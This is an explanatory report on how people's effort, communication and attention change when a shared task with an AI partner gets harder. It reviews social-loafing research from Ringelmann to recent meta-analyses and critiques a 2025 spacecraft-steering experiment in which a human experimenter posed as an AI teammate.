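# How harder tasks change people's effort, communication and attention with an AI partner

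## What counts as effort, loafing and an AI partner

An AI partner is an artificial agent that shares a task and its outcome with a person. Examples include a robot arm that inspects circuit boards before a worker looks at them and a program that steers a vehicle jointly with two people. How people in such teams respond when the work gets harder is an open question. They might stop trying, or keep working but attend only to their own part of the job. They might also have more to do than they can handle, so that results get worse while effort stays high.

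In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams steer a simulated spacecraft in virtual reality. Teams that believed one member was an AI fell behind all-human teams once the course became difficult. The researchers suggest in one place that people working with an AI "disengage or feel overwhelmed", and in another that they concentrate on their individual performance. Disengaging, feeling overwhelmed and focusing on one's own performance are different conditions. Someone who has stopped trying needs a reason to try, which would not help someone who is already at their limit.

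Telling them apart takes some vocabulary, and most of it comes from experiments in which people pulled on ropes and shouted.

### Ropes and shouting

When several people do the same job, it matters how their work is counted. In collective work, all contributions go into one product, as when two apple pickers fill the same crate. In coactive work, the pickers work at the same tree but each fills a separate crate.

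Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured collective work in the 1880s. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, give his rope-pulling figures: one person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg, and eight with 248 kg, less than four times the force of one person. For decades psychologists knew the result only from a short German summary of 1927. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, went back to his own article and found that he mainly wanted to know how workers should push or pull a load, and that comparing groups with individuals was a side interest. He attributed the groups' shortfall to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part.

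The psychologist Ivan Steiner later gave the shortfall a general form. Hackman, in *Why Teams Don't Work*, remembers him writing it on the board for a class of graduate students:

AP = PP − PL

Actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. In rope pulling, eight people who can each pull 63 kg have a potential of 504 kg, but Ringelmann's groups of eight pulled 256 kg less than that. Steiner identified two possible causes, coordination loss and lost motivation. Coordination loss occurs when people pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions, which lowers the group's output even if no one tries less.

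Ringelmann's group totals can't show whether larger groups lost force because people coordinated poorly or because they pulled less hard. Steiner favored coordination because the missing force was roughly proportional to the number of pairs who had to synchronize. Two pullers form one pair, three form three, and eight form twenty-eight, and in all three cases the missing force comes to nine or ten kilograms per pair. But the same curve appears if each added person makes everybody pull about 7 percent less hard.

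*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) separated lost effort from lost coordination by having students pull a rope with people who only pretended to pull. The researchers first repeated Ringelmann's rope pull with 17 groups of six male students, using a wooden frame with footrests and a taut rope to minimize slipping and crooked pulling. Pairs reached 91% of the sum of their solo pulls, trios 82%, and groups of six 78%. The researchers then tested new students one at a time, each with five confederates who secretly worked for them. All six wore blindfolds, supposedly because the study concerned visual feedback. The real participant stood at the front, while a confederate behind him made the rope sway by an inch or two and there were occasional sounds of exertion. No one else pulled, so there could be no coordination loss. The 36 students whose data were kept did not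 become suspicious, yet they still pulled less hard than they did alone. They pulled at about 90% of solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling, 85% with two others, and 86% with five.

Latané and colleagues took this to mean that reduced effort accounts for virtually all of the loss in that setup. That seems right for pairs and trios, but it leaves roughly a third of the loss unexplained in groups of six, and Ingham and colleagues themselves warned against comparing their two studies too strictly. Levinger later pointed out a subtler problem to Latané's group. Students who were not pulling stood and watched, so a man pulling alone had five spectators and a man pulling in a "group" of six had none. Perhaps nobody slacked in the group, and people pulled harder alone because they had an audience.

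The shouting study dealt with this. In a first experiment, Latané and colleagues had male students clap and cheer as loudly as they could, and the familiar pattern appeared. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their individual outputs, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%. In the second experiment, each man wore a blindfold and headphones that played a loud recording of six people shouting, so he could not hear himself or anyone else. The experimenters could switch one man's headphones to a different track, telling him that all six were about to shout while the other five heard that he would shout alone. The audience stayed the same size throughout.

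| What the man believed | Shouting in a real group | Shouting alone without knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| One other person is shouting | 66% of solo output | 82% |
| Five others are shouting | 36% | 74% |

The right-hand column contains only reduced effort; the left-hand one contains reduced effort and coordination loss together. Latané and colleagues concluded that each accounts for about half of the shortfall. (In pairs effort accounts for slightly more than half, in groups of six for about two fifths.)

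They called the effort part social loafing, and defined it as "a decrease in individual effort due to the social presence of other persons". This definition is looser than the experiment, which kept the number of people in the room constant and varied whether a man thought his shout would be combined with other people's. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, a review of the work that followed, emphasizes that people put less effort into a task when their efforts are combined than when each person's counts individually. This report uses "social loafing" in that sense.

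Why would anyone do this? One of the explanations that Latané and colleagues offer is simple arithmetic. If a group of *n* people shares the credit equally, each member gets back only 1/*n* of whatever an extra bit of personal effort earns, but pays the whole cost of it in fatigue. Shepperd distinguishes two further motives. A free rider slacks because the others will manage anyway. Someone showing the "sucker effect" slacks because the others are slacking and does not want to carry them. In a 1983 experiment by Norbert Kerr, people pumped air less hard with a capable partner who worked hard, and also less hard with a capable partner who did little. When an idler merely worked beside them, with separate results, they kept going at full strength. It is easy to imagine free riding on a very good machine. Whether anyone minds being a machine's sucker is less obvious. (A later theory, the Collective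 Effort Model, turns reasons of this kind into predictions about when people loaf.)

### Three ways to ruin a dinner

When people pull ropes or shout, output is a fair measure of effort, which is a large part of why psychologists liked those tasks. In most other work, output and effort diverge. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, find no agreed definition of effort across the sciences and no single measure of it. Some researchers mean the force a person applies, and others mean the resources a person uses up. A third group treats effort as what determines how close a person's performance comes to the limit set by their capacity and the demands of the task. This third definition suits the present question best, but it is awkward to use because one has to know the limit, which changes with practice and fatigue.

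Disengagement means withdrawing effort or attention from the task as a whole. Unlike loafing, it can happen when a person works alone, as when someone gives up on a crossword that seems hopeless. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a review, describes Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory, which holds that effort rises with difficulty as long as success seems possible and worth the trouble, then drops sharply.

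People can also focus on their own part, which here means that they keep up the effort on their own role but communicate and coordinate less. Some evidence suggests that pressure has this effect in ordinary human teams. In *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) report that the effect of stress on team performance became much weaker once they controlled for how far members kept the whole team in mind. Finally, overload means having more demands than one can handle, so that performance falls although effort stays high.

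Suppose two cooks share a dinner service, one at the grill and the other on sauces and side dishes, and forty orders arrive at once. If the grill cook disengages, he stops reading the order slips and lets the steaks sit. If he retreats to his own part, he cooks the steaks perfectly but stops calling out when they will be ready, so they go out with cold potatoes. If he is overloaded, he works faster than he has all evening, but he burns two steaks, forgets a table and doesn't answer his colleague because he hasn't heard her. In all three cases the diners get a bad meal and the cook goes quiet, so an observer couldn't learn much about which had happened from the diners' complaints or a count of the cook's words.

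Loafing would look like a mild case of the first, except that the same cook would work harder on evenings when the restaurant counted his dishes separately.

### What "harder" can mean

The kitchen work can also get harder in several ways. The menu may require finer skill, such as cooking steaks to an exact temperature. It may require more coordination, such as getting five dishes to the table at the same moment. Or there may be more orders than two people can fill before closing time, so their chance of success falls whatever they do. Wood, in *Task complexity*, makes a related distinction between the complexity of a task's component acts and the complexity of coordinating them, and adds a third kind, dynamic complexity.

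A harder task can demand finer skill, demand more coordination or lower the chance of success, and people should respond differently to each. Under Brehm's theory, a demand for finer skill should raise effort until the person can no longer meet it. Coordination takes attention for talking and timing, so we would expect a demand for more of it to cause coordination loss, and people may keep to their own stations. A falling chance of success is the most likely of the three to make people disengage. In the theory, effort depends on how difficult the person thinks the task is. When people cannot tell, they go by how much success matters to them, according to *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent*, a recent paper that builds on the theory. People with an unfamiliar AI partner may well be unable to judge the difficulty, at least for the first few rounds.

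Experiments rarely change just one of these things at a time. Qin and colleagues made their course harder by shrinking the rings that the spacecraft had to fly through. This led to more failures, and plausibly also required finer steering and closer timing between the pilots.

### Less effort than when?

A claim that people try less with an AI partner is incomplete without a stated comparison. Researchers use three different comparisons, which readers and sometimes the researchers themselves confuse.

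The first comparison is between working with an AI and working alone, and it is the only one that tests loafing as defined above. A person in an empty room is a poor baseline, because the mere presence or effort of a co-worker can change how hard someone works, which is known as a peer effect. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) handled this well by having a robot present for both groups. One group checked circuit boards that the robot had already inspected. The "alone" group checked their own boards while the same robot worked on a different set nearby, which is coactive work in the strict sense.

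The second compares working with an AI to working with another human. Suppose people score 100 for effort when they work separately. If they score 80 with a human and 80 with an AI, they are loafing in both teams, but the comparison shows no difference. If they score 115 with a human and 100 with an AI, the comparison shows a clear gap even though nobody is loafing, because the human partner raised their effort and the AI did not. The spacecraft experiment makes this second kind of comparison. In an earlier robot experiment, described by Cymek and colleagues, people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a human and with a robot. A design like that can address both questions.

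The third is a label-only comparison, in which the partner behaves identically for everyone, but some participants are told it is a human and others that it is an AI. As with the blindfolds and the swaying rope, only belief varies, so a difference between the groups shows that the belief matters. It does not show loafing unless some participants also work separately, and the comparison leaves out whatever real AI systems do differently from people.

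Many experiments of the second and third kinds use no AI. They are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine. This lets researchers study a teammate more capable than any they could build, and it keeps software failures out of the data. But the hidden person usually knows what the study is about, can tire or improve, and may adjust to a team without meaning to. In Qin and colleagues' study, one experimenter who was an expert at the task used a voice changer to play an AI called Alice for every team.

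A Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the "AI", isolates the effect of the label only if the same person, acting in the same way, is also presented to other participants as a human. In the spacecraft experiment, a volunteer who had never done the task before took the AI's role in the all-human teams, so the partner's skill and voice changed along with the label.

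## The spacecraft experiment that raised the question

Three researchers at Columbia University posted the spacecraft experiment as a preprint in January 2025. Qin and colleagues report that teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, "especially when task difficulty increased". Their data support the first part of that claim fairly well, at least for these particular teams. The evidence for the part about difficulty is weaker, and that part matters for how people respond when work with an AI gets harder.

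### Three pilots, one craft

In the Apollo Distributed Control Task, named after the crippled Apollo 13 mission, three people fly one spacecraft through a series of rings and back to Earth. The yaw pilot steers left and right, the pitch pilot steers up and down, and the thrust pilot sets the speed. Each looks out of a different window and sees only part of what lies ahead. Random turbulence repeatedly knocks the craft off course, so the two steering pilots have to keep correcting it.

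Each trial has fifteen rings. The first five have a radius 2.5 times that of the spacecraft, the next five 2 times, and the last five 1.5 times. If the spacecraft hits or misses a ring, the trial ends and the pilots see "Failure" in their headsets.

A companion paper, *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes the same task with all-human teams and gives more of the rules. Teams flew 45 trials in each of three sessions, at least a day apart, and earned money for successful trials. They had 55 seconds per trial, but the course took at least 60 at the default speed. The thrust pilot therefore had to speed up, which left the other two less time to line up each ring. The three sessions add up to 135 trials and 2,025 rings. The highest possible score in the AI experiment is also 2,025, so the schedule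 was presumably the same.

Every five trials, instructions over the headphones changed the rules on talking. Sometimes the pilots had to stay silent, sometimes they could use only command words such as "up" or "slower", and sometimes they could say whatever they liked.

Ten of the teams consisted of three volunteers. Another twelve consisted of two volunteers and Alice, the experimenter who posed as an AI and always took the thrust seat. An instructional video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art system that could communicate and collaborate in real time. Each volunteer on Alice's teams also had a human teammate, so anyone who slacked off was letting down another person too. Qin and colleagues call these "dyad teams", a name that could wrongly suggest one person working alone with a machine.

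### What changed with Alice aboard

Over the whole experiment, all-human teams passed clearly more rings (F = 23.3, P = 0.0001). F is the ratio of the variation between the two groups to the variation within them. P is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two kinds of team did not differ, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. The table gives the P values for each level of difficulty. The researchers examined speech, control actions and pupils in the four seconds around each ring that the craft passed. A control action is one press of the trackpad, however long the pilot holds it.

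| Measure | With Alice, compared with all-human teams | Easy rings | Intermediate rings | Hard rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings passed | Fewer | 0.44 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| Speech frequency | Lower | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Speech duration | Shorter | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Control actions, yaw pilot | More | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.039 |
| Control actions, pitch pilot | More | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.023 |
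| Pupil size | Larger at first, then flat | Significant for pitch pilot only | Significant for pitch pilot only | No further widening, unlike in all-human teams |
| Blink rate, yaw pilot | Higher | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Blink rate, pitch pilot | Higher | 0.78 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

(For the yaw pilot's control actions on intermediate rings, the preprint has P = 0.5247 beside an F of 49.8. That must be a misprint, since an F of that size gives a P far below 0.0001.)

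In all-human teams, the volunteers' pupils widened as the craft approached a ring, narrowed just before it went through, and widened again afterwards. Volunteers flying with Alice had wider pupils throughout, and this pattern was much weaker.

Qin and colleagues also recorded brain waves from the two steering pilots and calculated how closely their signals matched, but the results are largely inconclusive. In the theta band (slow waves of 4 to 8 cycles per second), the signals matched more closely in teams with Alice (P = 0.026). The three other bands showed no significant difference overall. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless treat lower synchrony in the faster alpha and beta bands as an effect of Alice and a possible marker of poor teamwork. In the companion paper, they used a different measure of synchrony and found no relation between it and performance.

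After the first session, volunteers rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than all-human teams rated their thrust pilots. By the third session those differences were negligible, and trust in Alice had risen significantly from each session to the next. In the companion paper, members of all-human teams rated one another as less helpful with each session, so the differences may have shrunk partly because ratings of the human pilots fell.

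The gap in rings did not close as trust grew. It was not significant in the first session (P = 0.11), but it was in the second (P = 0.003) and the third (P = 0.001). If wariness of an unfamiliar machine had been holding people back, we would expect a significant gap at first that faded in later sessions.

### Where the two explanations come from

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations for what the volunteers were doing, one of them based on how much teams talked. As the rings got smaller, all-human teams talked slightly more and teams with Alice talked less. The researchers infer that "participants may focus more on individual performance when collaborating with AI".

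The other is based on pupil size. People's pupils widened as the rings got smaller in all-human teams, but not in teams with Alice. Qin and colleagues say this is "possibly due to the human tendency to disengage or feel overwhelmed".

The idea that people attend to their own part is based on how much they talked, and the idea that they give up or have too much to do is based on their pupil size. The researchers never test one idea against the other. The second idea also covers two nearly opposite conditions. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with excitement, so someone whose pupils stop widening might have stopped trying, or might already have been at their limit on the easy rings.

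Blink rate doesn't settle the question, because Qin and colleagues interpret the increase as either lower engagement or higher mental load. They also write that both steering pilots blinked significantly more with Alice in every session and under every rule on talking, but by their own figures, the increase was significant in five of six comparisons for the yaw pilot and in none for the pitch pilot.

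The speech evidence is less straightforward than it looks because the team totals include Alice's own speech. By seat, speech frequency dropped significantly only for the thrust pilot (P = 0.046), not for the yaw pilot (P = 0.12) or the pitch pilot (P = 0.08). The experimenter had the thrust seat as Alice, so the clearest drop reflects the experimenter speaking less often than the novices who had that seat in all-human teams. Speech duration fits the researchers' account better. Yaw pilots spoke for significantly less time with Alice (P = 0.03), and the drop for pitch pilots was close to significant (P = 0.06).

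Even so, the link with difficulty is weak. If people stopped talking to their teammates because the rings got small, the gap in speech should widen over a trial. But speech frequency differed significantly only on the easy rings. Speech duration differed at all three levels, and the statistical evidence for a gap was weakest on the hard rings. Qin and colleagues describe the rise in one group and the fall in the other, but they report no test of whether the two trends differ.

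The speech data may also be incomplete. In the companion paper, the speech-detection software failed for at least one member of each of ten all-human teams, which left seven teams for the analysis. The AI experiment uses speech from ten all-human teams. If these came from the same pool, at least three of them were teams for which the software had failed, and Qin and colleagues do not mention a fix. Missed speech could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

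### The gap without any talking

All-human teams passed more rings than teams with Alice even in the silent trials (P = 0.0016), when nobody could speak, so people talking less because of Alice cannot explain the gap in those trials. The gap was about as clear as in trials with command words (P = 0.0024) or free speech (P = 0.0013).

Being allowed to talk also made no significant difference to the scores of either kind of team, so talking less is unlikely to have made people miss many rings.

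Talking could still have affected the silent trials. These came in blocks of five, mixed in with blocks where the pilots could speak, so a team might agree on a way of flying in one block and use it in the next. A team that talked less would have fewer such agreements to use. A pilot can also focus on their own part of the task without any change in speech, for instance by watching only the left and right edges of the next ring and ignoring whether the craft is coming in too low. The silent trials are evidence against reduced talk as the main cause of the gap, but they leave open whether people paid less attention to one another.

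In teams with Alice, people's pupils were larger when the rules allowed speech, while in all-human teams the rules made little difference. Qin and colleagues suggest that open communication with Alice may have added to mental load or arousal. But the gap in rings between the two kinds of team did not shrink in the silent trials, and it should have if this extra load was the reason teams with Alice got fewer rings.

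### More presses, and what they might mean

In the teams that flew with Alice, both steering pilots pressed their trackpads far more often than their counterparts in all-human teams. Of the experiment's results, this one fits worst with social loafing, in which people do less. It also fits badly with plain disengagement, at least if that means letting go of the controls.

Combined with the shorter speech, the extra pressing looks more like people focusing on their own part of the task and communicating less. Qin and colleagues interpret the extra presses as overcompensation, an attempt to make up for what people saw as Alice's shortcomings. This resembles social compensation in human groups, where people sometimes work harder because they expect the others to do badly. The difficulty with this interpretation is that neither steering pilot could do Alice's job. Alice set the speed, and pressing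 left or up could not change it.

The pattern across difficulty levels casts doubt on the researchers' view that the extra pressing also disrupted coordination and so made the teams miss rings. The F values can be converted into standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing gaps on different scales. Yaw pilots with Alice pressed more than those without her by 2.8 standard deviations on easy rings, 3.0 on intermediate rings and 1.0 on hard rings. For pitch pilots, the gaps were 2.6, 2.7 and 1.1. The extra pressing was therefore very large on the easy rings, where it did no detectable harm, and smallest on the hard rings, where the teams with Alice did worse.

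The drop on hard rings might mean that people with Alice were starting to give up there. It might also reflect the fact that fewer flights got that far, because averages based on fewer moments vary more, and more variation shrinks a difference measured in standard deviations.

Flying speed could also explain the more frequent steering presses, without any psychological cause. At the default speed, the craft meets a ring roughly every four seconds, so each four-second window in which the researchers counted presses contains about one ring's worth of steering. If Alice flew faster than the novices did, each window would contain more, and the steering pilots would press more often and have less time to get each correction right. Alice and the human thrust pilots pressed about equally often (P = 0.74), but this is weak evidence that they flew at similar speeds, because a short tap and a long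 hold both count as one press. Qin and colleagues report no flying speeds.

The number of presses is a rough measure of effort, because a pilot who holds the pad down for two seconds scores one and a nervous pilot who taps eight times scores eight. The extra presses make it less likely that pilots were loafing, but they don't show that anyone was trying harder.

### Does the gap really grow?

The gap between team types was significant on the two harder kinds of ring but not on easy rings, and from this Qin and colleagues argue that Alice did more damage on harder rings. This is a common mistake, since two results can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold and still be compatible with each other. Showing that the gap grows requires a test of whether the effect of team type depends on difficulty, and the researchers report no such test.

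The gap in rings passed is about 0.3 standard deviations on easy rings, 1.0 on intermediate rings and 0.9 on hard rings. It appears to widen after the easy rings but not to keep growing. With 22 teams, however, each figure could easily be off by 0.8 or 0.9 in either direction, so the increase may not be real.

The results for intermediate and hard rings are close to the threshold for statistical significance. Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction compensates by requiring a smaller P value for each test. With three levels of difficulty, P would have to be below about 0.017. The caption under the researchers' chart mentions a Bonferroni correction, but the P values of 0.027 and 0.049 are what the F values give without one, so neither result would be significant after correction.

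The way a trial works causes a deeper problem. Because the rings always shrink and any miss ends the flight, a team gets to try a hard ring only after passing ten larger ones, so the number of hard rings it passes depends on how well it flies the easy ones. Suppose one team passes each easy ring with a probability of 95% and another with 90%, and they are equally good at the intermediate and hard rings. The better team reaches the intermediate rings in 77% of its trials, and the other in 59%. Over many trials, the weaker team passes 14% fewer easy rings, but 24% fewer intermediate rings and 24% fewer hard ones. Its shortfall grows after the easy rings without any change in effort, attention or mental load.

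A fairer score would be the share of rings passed among those a team reached. Even this score would compare only the flights that were going well, and those flights may differ between the two groups.

The results for the three difficulty levels are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. Their F values are 0.6, 5.7 and 4.4, which sum to 10.7, yet F for all rings together is 23.3. F for the total cannot be larger than that sum if the counts at the three levels add up to the total and teams that do well at one level tend to do well at the next. Teams should show this tendency, since they have to pass the easy rings to reach the others. The results by level may use something other than a plain count of rings, or there may be an error. Until this is resolved, the comparison across difficulty levels deserves less trust than the overall gap.

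Other things also change as the rings get smaller. The smallest rings always come last, when the timer has nearly run out and the team has been concentrating for longest. Time pressure or fatigue might affect people differently when they fly with an AI.

The time windows for speech, presses and pupils center on rings that the craft passed through, so the data seem to leave out the last seconds before a miss, when a pilot who had stopped trying would be easiest to spot.

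### What else differed between the teams

The overall gap is large enough that chance is a poor explanation for it. But the two groups also differed in many other ways, so the *belief* that Alice was an AI may not have caused the gap.

Qin and colleagues tested the all-human teams first and the teams with Alice in a later phase. They did not randomly assign volunteers to fly with a person or with Alice. If the volunteers, the equipment or the researchers' habits changed between the phases, the change would look like an effect of the AI.

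Besides being an expert, Alice flew from a 32-inch monitor with a keyboard, while the novices in the other teams wore a headset and used a trackpad. The researchers find it more striking, given these differences, that teams with an expert did worse. But an expert's way of flying doesn't necessarily suit two beginners. The experimenter had trained to behave consistently from trial to trial, which is good practice in a Wizard of Oz study but may have hurt the teamwork. A novice who sees the craft swerving may slow down, whereas someone trying to treat all teams alike may not.

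A person played Alice, although Qin and colleagues attribute part of the gap on hard rings to the AI's limitations in adapting to people. If Alice adapted poorly, the cause was either that person's need to be consistent or the monitor and keyboard, so the result is not evidence of how real AI systems behave.

Role assignment may also have mattered. In the companion paper, Qin and colleagues explain that all-human teams drew new roles for each session. A volunteer could steer on the first day and set the speed on the second, and so learn what the thrust pilot can see and how quickly the craft responds. If the same ten or so teams were the comparison group here, they had a form of cross-training that the teams with Alice could not get, because Alice was always the thrust pilot. This advantage would first appear in the second session, which is when the gap in rings became significant, though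 that may be a coincidence.

The researchers conclude that all-human teams gained more from experience than teams with Alice did, but they again rely on separate tests of each group. Neither group improved significantly over the three sessions (P = 0.079 for all-human teams and P = 0.061 for teams with Alice). In the companion paper, 17 all-human teams did improve significantly. The results may differ because the AI experiment had fewer teams or because of how it was analyzed. Its P values match a test that treats the three sessions as if different teams had flown them, which can easily miss steady improvement within each team.

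The analysis included 10 of the 23 all-human teams and 12 of the 13 teams with Alice. The researchers excluded six teams, five of them all-human, because a volunteer did not complete all three sessions. They excluded eight more all-human teams because of technical trouble with the computers or the brain-wave recordings.

Some of that imbalance is to be expected, since a team of three volunteers has one more person who can drop out and one more headset that can fail. But people may also be more likely to quit after a frustrating session. If weaker all-human teams quit more often, the ones that remained would be better than average. It seems that teams excluded for technical trouble could have been kept in the score comparison, because counting rings does not require brain-wave data. The companion paper reports ring counts for 17 teams, which suggests that the researchers had more all-human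 scores than they used.

### Later versions and the open data

There seems to be no peer-reviewed version or independent replication of the experiment. Sajda's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), updated in March, still lists it as a preprint, although the companion paper appeared in *iScience* in 2025. A two-page symposium abstract by Qin and Sajda, in *Teaming with AI*, repeats the main findings and adds no new experiment with Alice. The caption to its chart of rings passed gives 17 teams, while the preprint gives 22, and the abstract does not explain the difference.

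The researchers posted their anonymized data and code. Anyone with some statistical training could use them to test whether the gap depends on difficulty, and perhaps to work out how often each team passed the hard rings it reached. It would take a new experiment to find out what happens when the same expert, with the same monitor and habits, controls the thrust but is presented as a human.

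## The view that people loaf and what it predicts for harder tasks

The extra trackpad presses in the spacecraft experiment don't look much like slacking, but social loafing is still a natural explanation to start with. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and the theory is more nuanced than its name. According to the theory, people put effort into shared work to the extent that they expect it to bring about something they want. That expectation can fail for several reasons, such as having a partner that seems able to do the job alone.

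### The chain from effort to reward

In 1993 the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams brought the research on loafing together in the Collective Effort Model. They based it on expectancy theory, which Shepperd applied to the same research that year. According to the theory, people work toward an outcome if they value it and believe that their actions affect whether they get it. Karau and Williams spelled out the many steps between effort and reward in collective work.

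Suppose two proofreaders check the same book and share a bonus if it goes to the printer clean. One of them wonders whether to read chapter nine again. In the model, her motivation depends on five things:

1. **Effort and own performance.** Would a second reading turn up misprints that she missed the first time?
2. **Own performance and group performance.** Would her partner have caught those misprints anyway?
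3. **Group performance and group outcome.** Would a cleaner chapter make the difference between getting the bonus and not getting it?
4. **Group outcome and own reward.** Would she get a fair share of the money or the credit?
5. **Value.** Does she care? The reward can be money, but also pride in the work or standing with colleagues.

The model multiplies these factors, so one factor near zero is enough to remove the motivation. Several moderate doubts also weaken it. If she gives each of the first four connections an 80% chance of holding, her effort is worth about 41% of the reward (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A proofreader working alone depends on only two connections, from effort to performance and from performance to reward, so at the same 80% the effort is worth 64% of the reward.

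A harder task can affect several of these factors, but not every effect counts as loafing. People loaf when they work less hard on pooled work than they would on separate work, so a link between effort and result that is equally weak in both cannot produce loafing. If chapter nine is in a language the proofreader barely knows, a second reading is pointless whether or not she has a partner. She may well give up, but that would be disengagement rather than loafing.

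The other connections do depend on the partner. Shepperd writes that people in a group may see no link between their own work and the result because they think the group will succeed without them or cannot succeed at all. A harder task makes the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. Which change matters more depends on how hard the task gets and how good the partner is, so the model does not predict whether people generally loaf more or less on harder tasks.

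### Reasons to hold back

Before the model, researchers had proposed narrower explanations, most of which amount to a weak point somewhere in the chain.

One explanation is that people loaf when the experimenter sees only a group total, because their own work can't be evaluated and they get no praise for effort or blame for idleness. Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané tested this with cheering in 1981. Students who believed the equipment could always pick out their own voice cheered as hard in groups as alone, while those who believed it never could held back even when they cheered alone. Task difficulty has no obvious bearing on this explanation, except that a hard task gives people a good excuse for a poor result.

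Another cause of loafing is dispensability, the sense that one's own contribution won't change the outcome. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun showed in 1983 that this depends on how the group is scored. Weaker members slacked when the best member's performance counted for the whole group, and stronger members slacked when the worst member's did. In both cases, extra effort from those who slacked was unlikely to change the score.

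People may also match the effort they expect from others. Jeffrey Jackson and Harkins argued in 1985 that people expect co-workers in a group to take it easy, so they lower their own effort to keep things fair. When Jackson and Harkins told participants how hard a partner intended to work, the participants matched that level and the usual loafing disappeared.

The sucker effect resembles matching but involves more resentment. In Kerr's air-pumping experiment, people were more forgiving of a partner who failed for lack of ability than of a capable one who idled. If that holds generally, the sucker effect should weaken on hard tasks, where a partner's failures are easier to excuse.

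People may also respond to a weak partner by working harder instead of loafing, which is called social compensation. In the first of three experiments on it, published in 1991, Williams and Karau compared people who generally trust others with people who don't. The distrustful people worked harder when their output was pooled than when it was counted separately. Williams and Karau argue that people compensate only if they expect the others to do too little and care about the joint result. If they don't care, a weak partner gives them another reason to stop working.

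Compensation matters here because harder tasks make a partner more likely to perform poorly. The same model that predicts loafing therefore also predicts that a person who doubts an AI can handle difficult cases, and who wants the team to succeed, will *raise* their effort as the work gets harder.

### How much people loaf

Karau and Williams tested their ideas with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, covering 78 studies. On average, people put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort when they worked collectively, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. A typical person whose work was pooled put in less effort than about two thirds of the people whose work counted separately.

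Loafing varied a lot around the average, much of it in the direction the model predicts. People loafed less, if at all, when they expected their co-workers to do badly. They also loafed less when they believed they had something unique to contribute, and they tended to loaf less on complex tasks than on simple ones. This last finding is the least secure, because complex tasks also tend to be more interesting, and interest by itself should reduce loafing.

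A later and much larger meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), found that teamwork had no overall effect on effort. It combined 622 comparisons between individual work and teamwork, including studies from a separate line of research on how teams *increase* effort. People worked harder or less hard in teams depending on whether their contribution was dispensable, whether they could compare themselves with others, and whether anyone could evaluate their work.

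The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average over experiments depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. For many years psychologists mostly ran ones that made loafing likely, with strangers, dull tasks and anonymous output. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, attribute the belief that group work almost inevitably reduces effort partly to this reliance on the laboratory. The figure of 0.44 describes experiments of that kind, so it would be a mistake to assume that a person who shares a task with an AI starts out with a loss of about that size.

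In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalyzed 302,576 swims from individual and relay races. First swimmers in a relay showed less effort than in their individual races, while later swimmers sometimes showed more. A plausible reason is that the first swimmer's effort is more dispensable. Three teammates can still make up a few tenths of a second lost on the first leg, but nobody can make up time lost on the last.

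Torka and colleagues also found that people's own reports reflected the change in their effort when they had measurably worked harder in a team, but not when they had measurably worked less. If people report no drop in effort with an AI partner on a questionnaire, that is therefore weak evidence that no drop occurred.

### Hard objects and complex mazes

The best-known evidence that difficulty reduces loafing comes from experiments that Harkins and Richard Petty published in 1982. In one task, students thought up as many uses as they could for an everyday object. With an easy object, students whose ideas went into a common pool came up with fewer than students whose ideas counted separately. With a hard object, pooling made no difference. Harkins and Petty also found that people who believed their contribution differed from everyone else's did not loaf, even though nobody could tell who had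 produced what.

Both findings fit the idea of dispensability. Anyone can think of uses for a knife, so one person's list will probably cover most of another's, but a good use for a broken doorknob may occur to only one person.

Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues (1985), in *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure*, tried to repeat the brainstorming result but found that the size of the loafing effect did not vary with difficulty. A panel of about 100 paid undergraduates came in every week and worked at computer terminals. The easy objects were a small kitchen knife and a shoebox, and the hard ones were a detached doorknob and a burned-out lightbulb. In each session, a student thought up uses for one object alone and for the other as a member of a group.

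This is only modest evidence against Harkins and Petty, because there was little loafing for difficulty to change. Over the two sessions, students averaged about 8.8 uses alone and 8.3 in a group, a drop of around 6%. In the first session, they produced slightly more in a group. Barefoot and colleagues also looked for an effect of difficulty when students memorized word pairs, some easy (*belief* and *faith*) and some hard (*gypsy* and *opaque*). Students made about twice as many errors on the hard lists but showed no clear loafing on either kind.

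The time students spent on the objects is more informative. They spent an average of 341 seconds on the easy pair and 291 on the hard pair, about 15% less. Barefoot and colleagues suppose that the easy objects were more fun. The drop in time on the harder task was not specific to group work, so an experiment that looked only at people in teams could easily mistake it for loafing.

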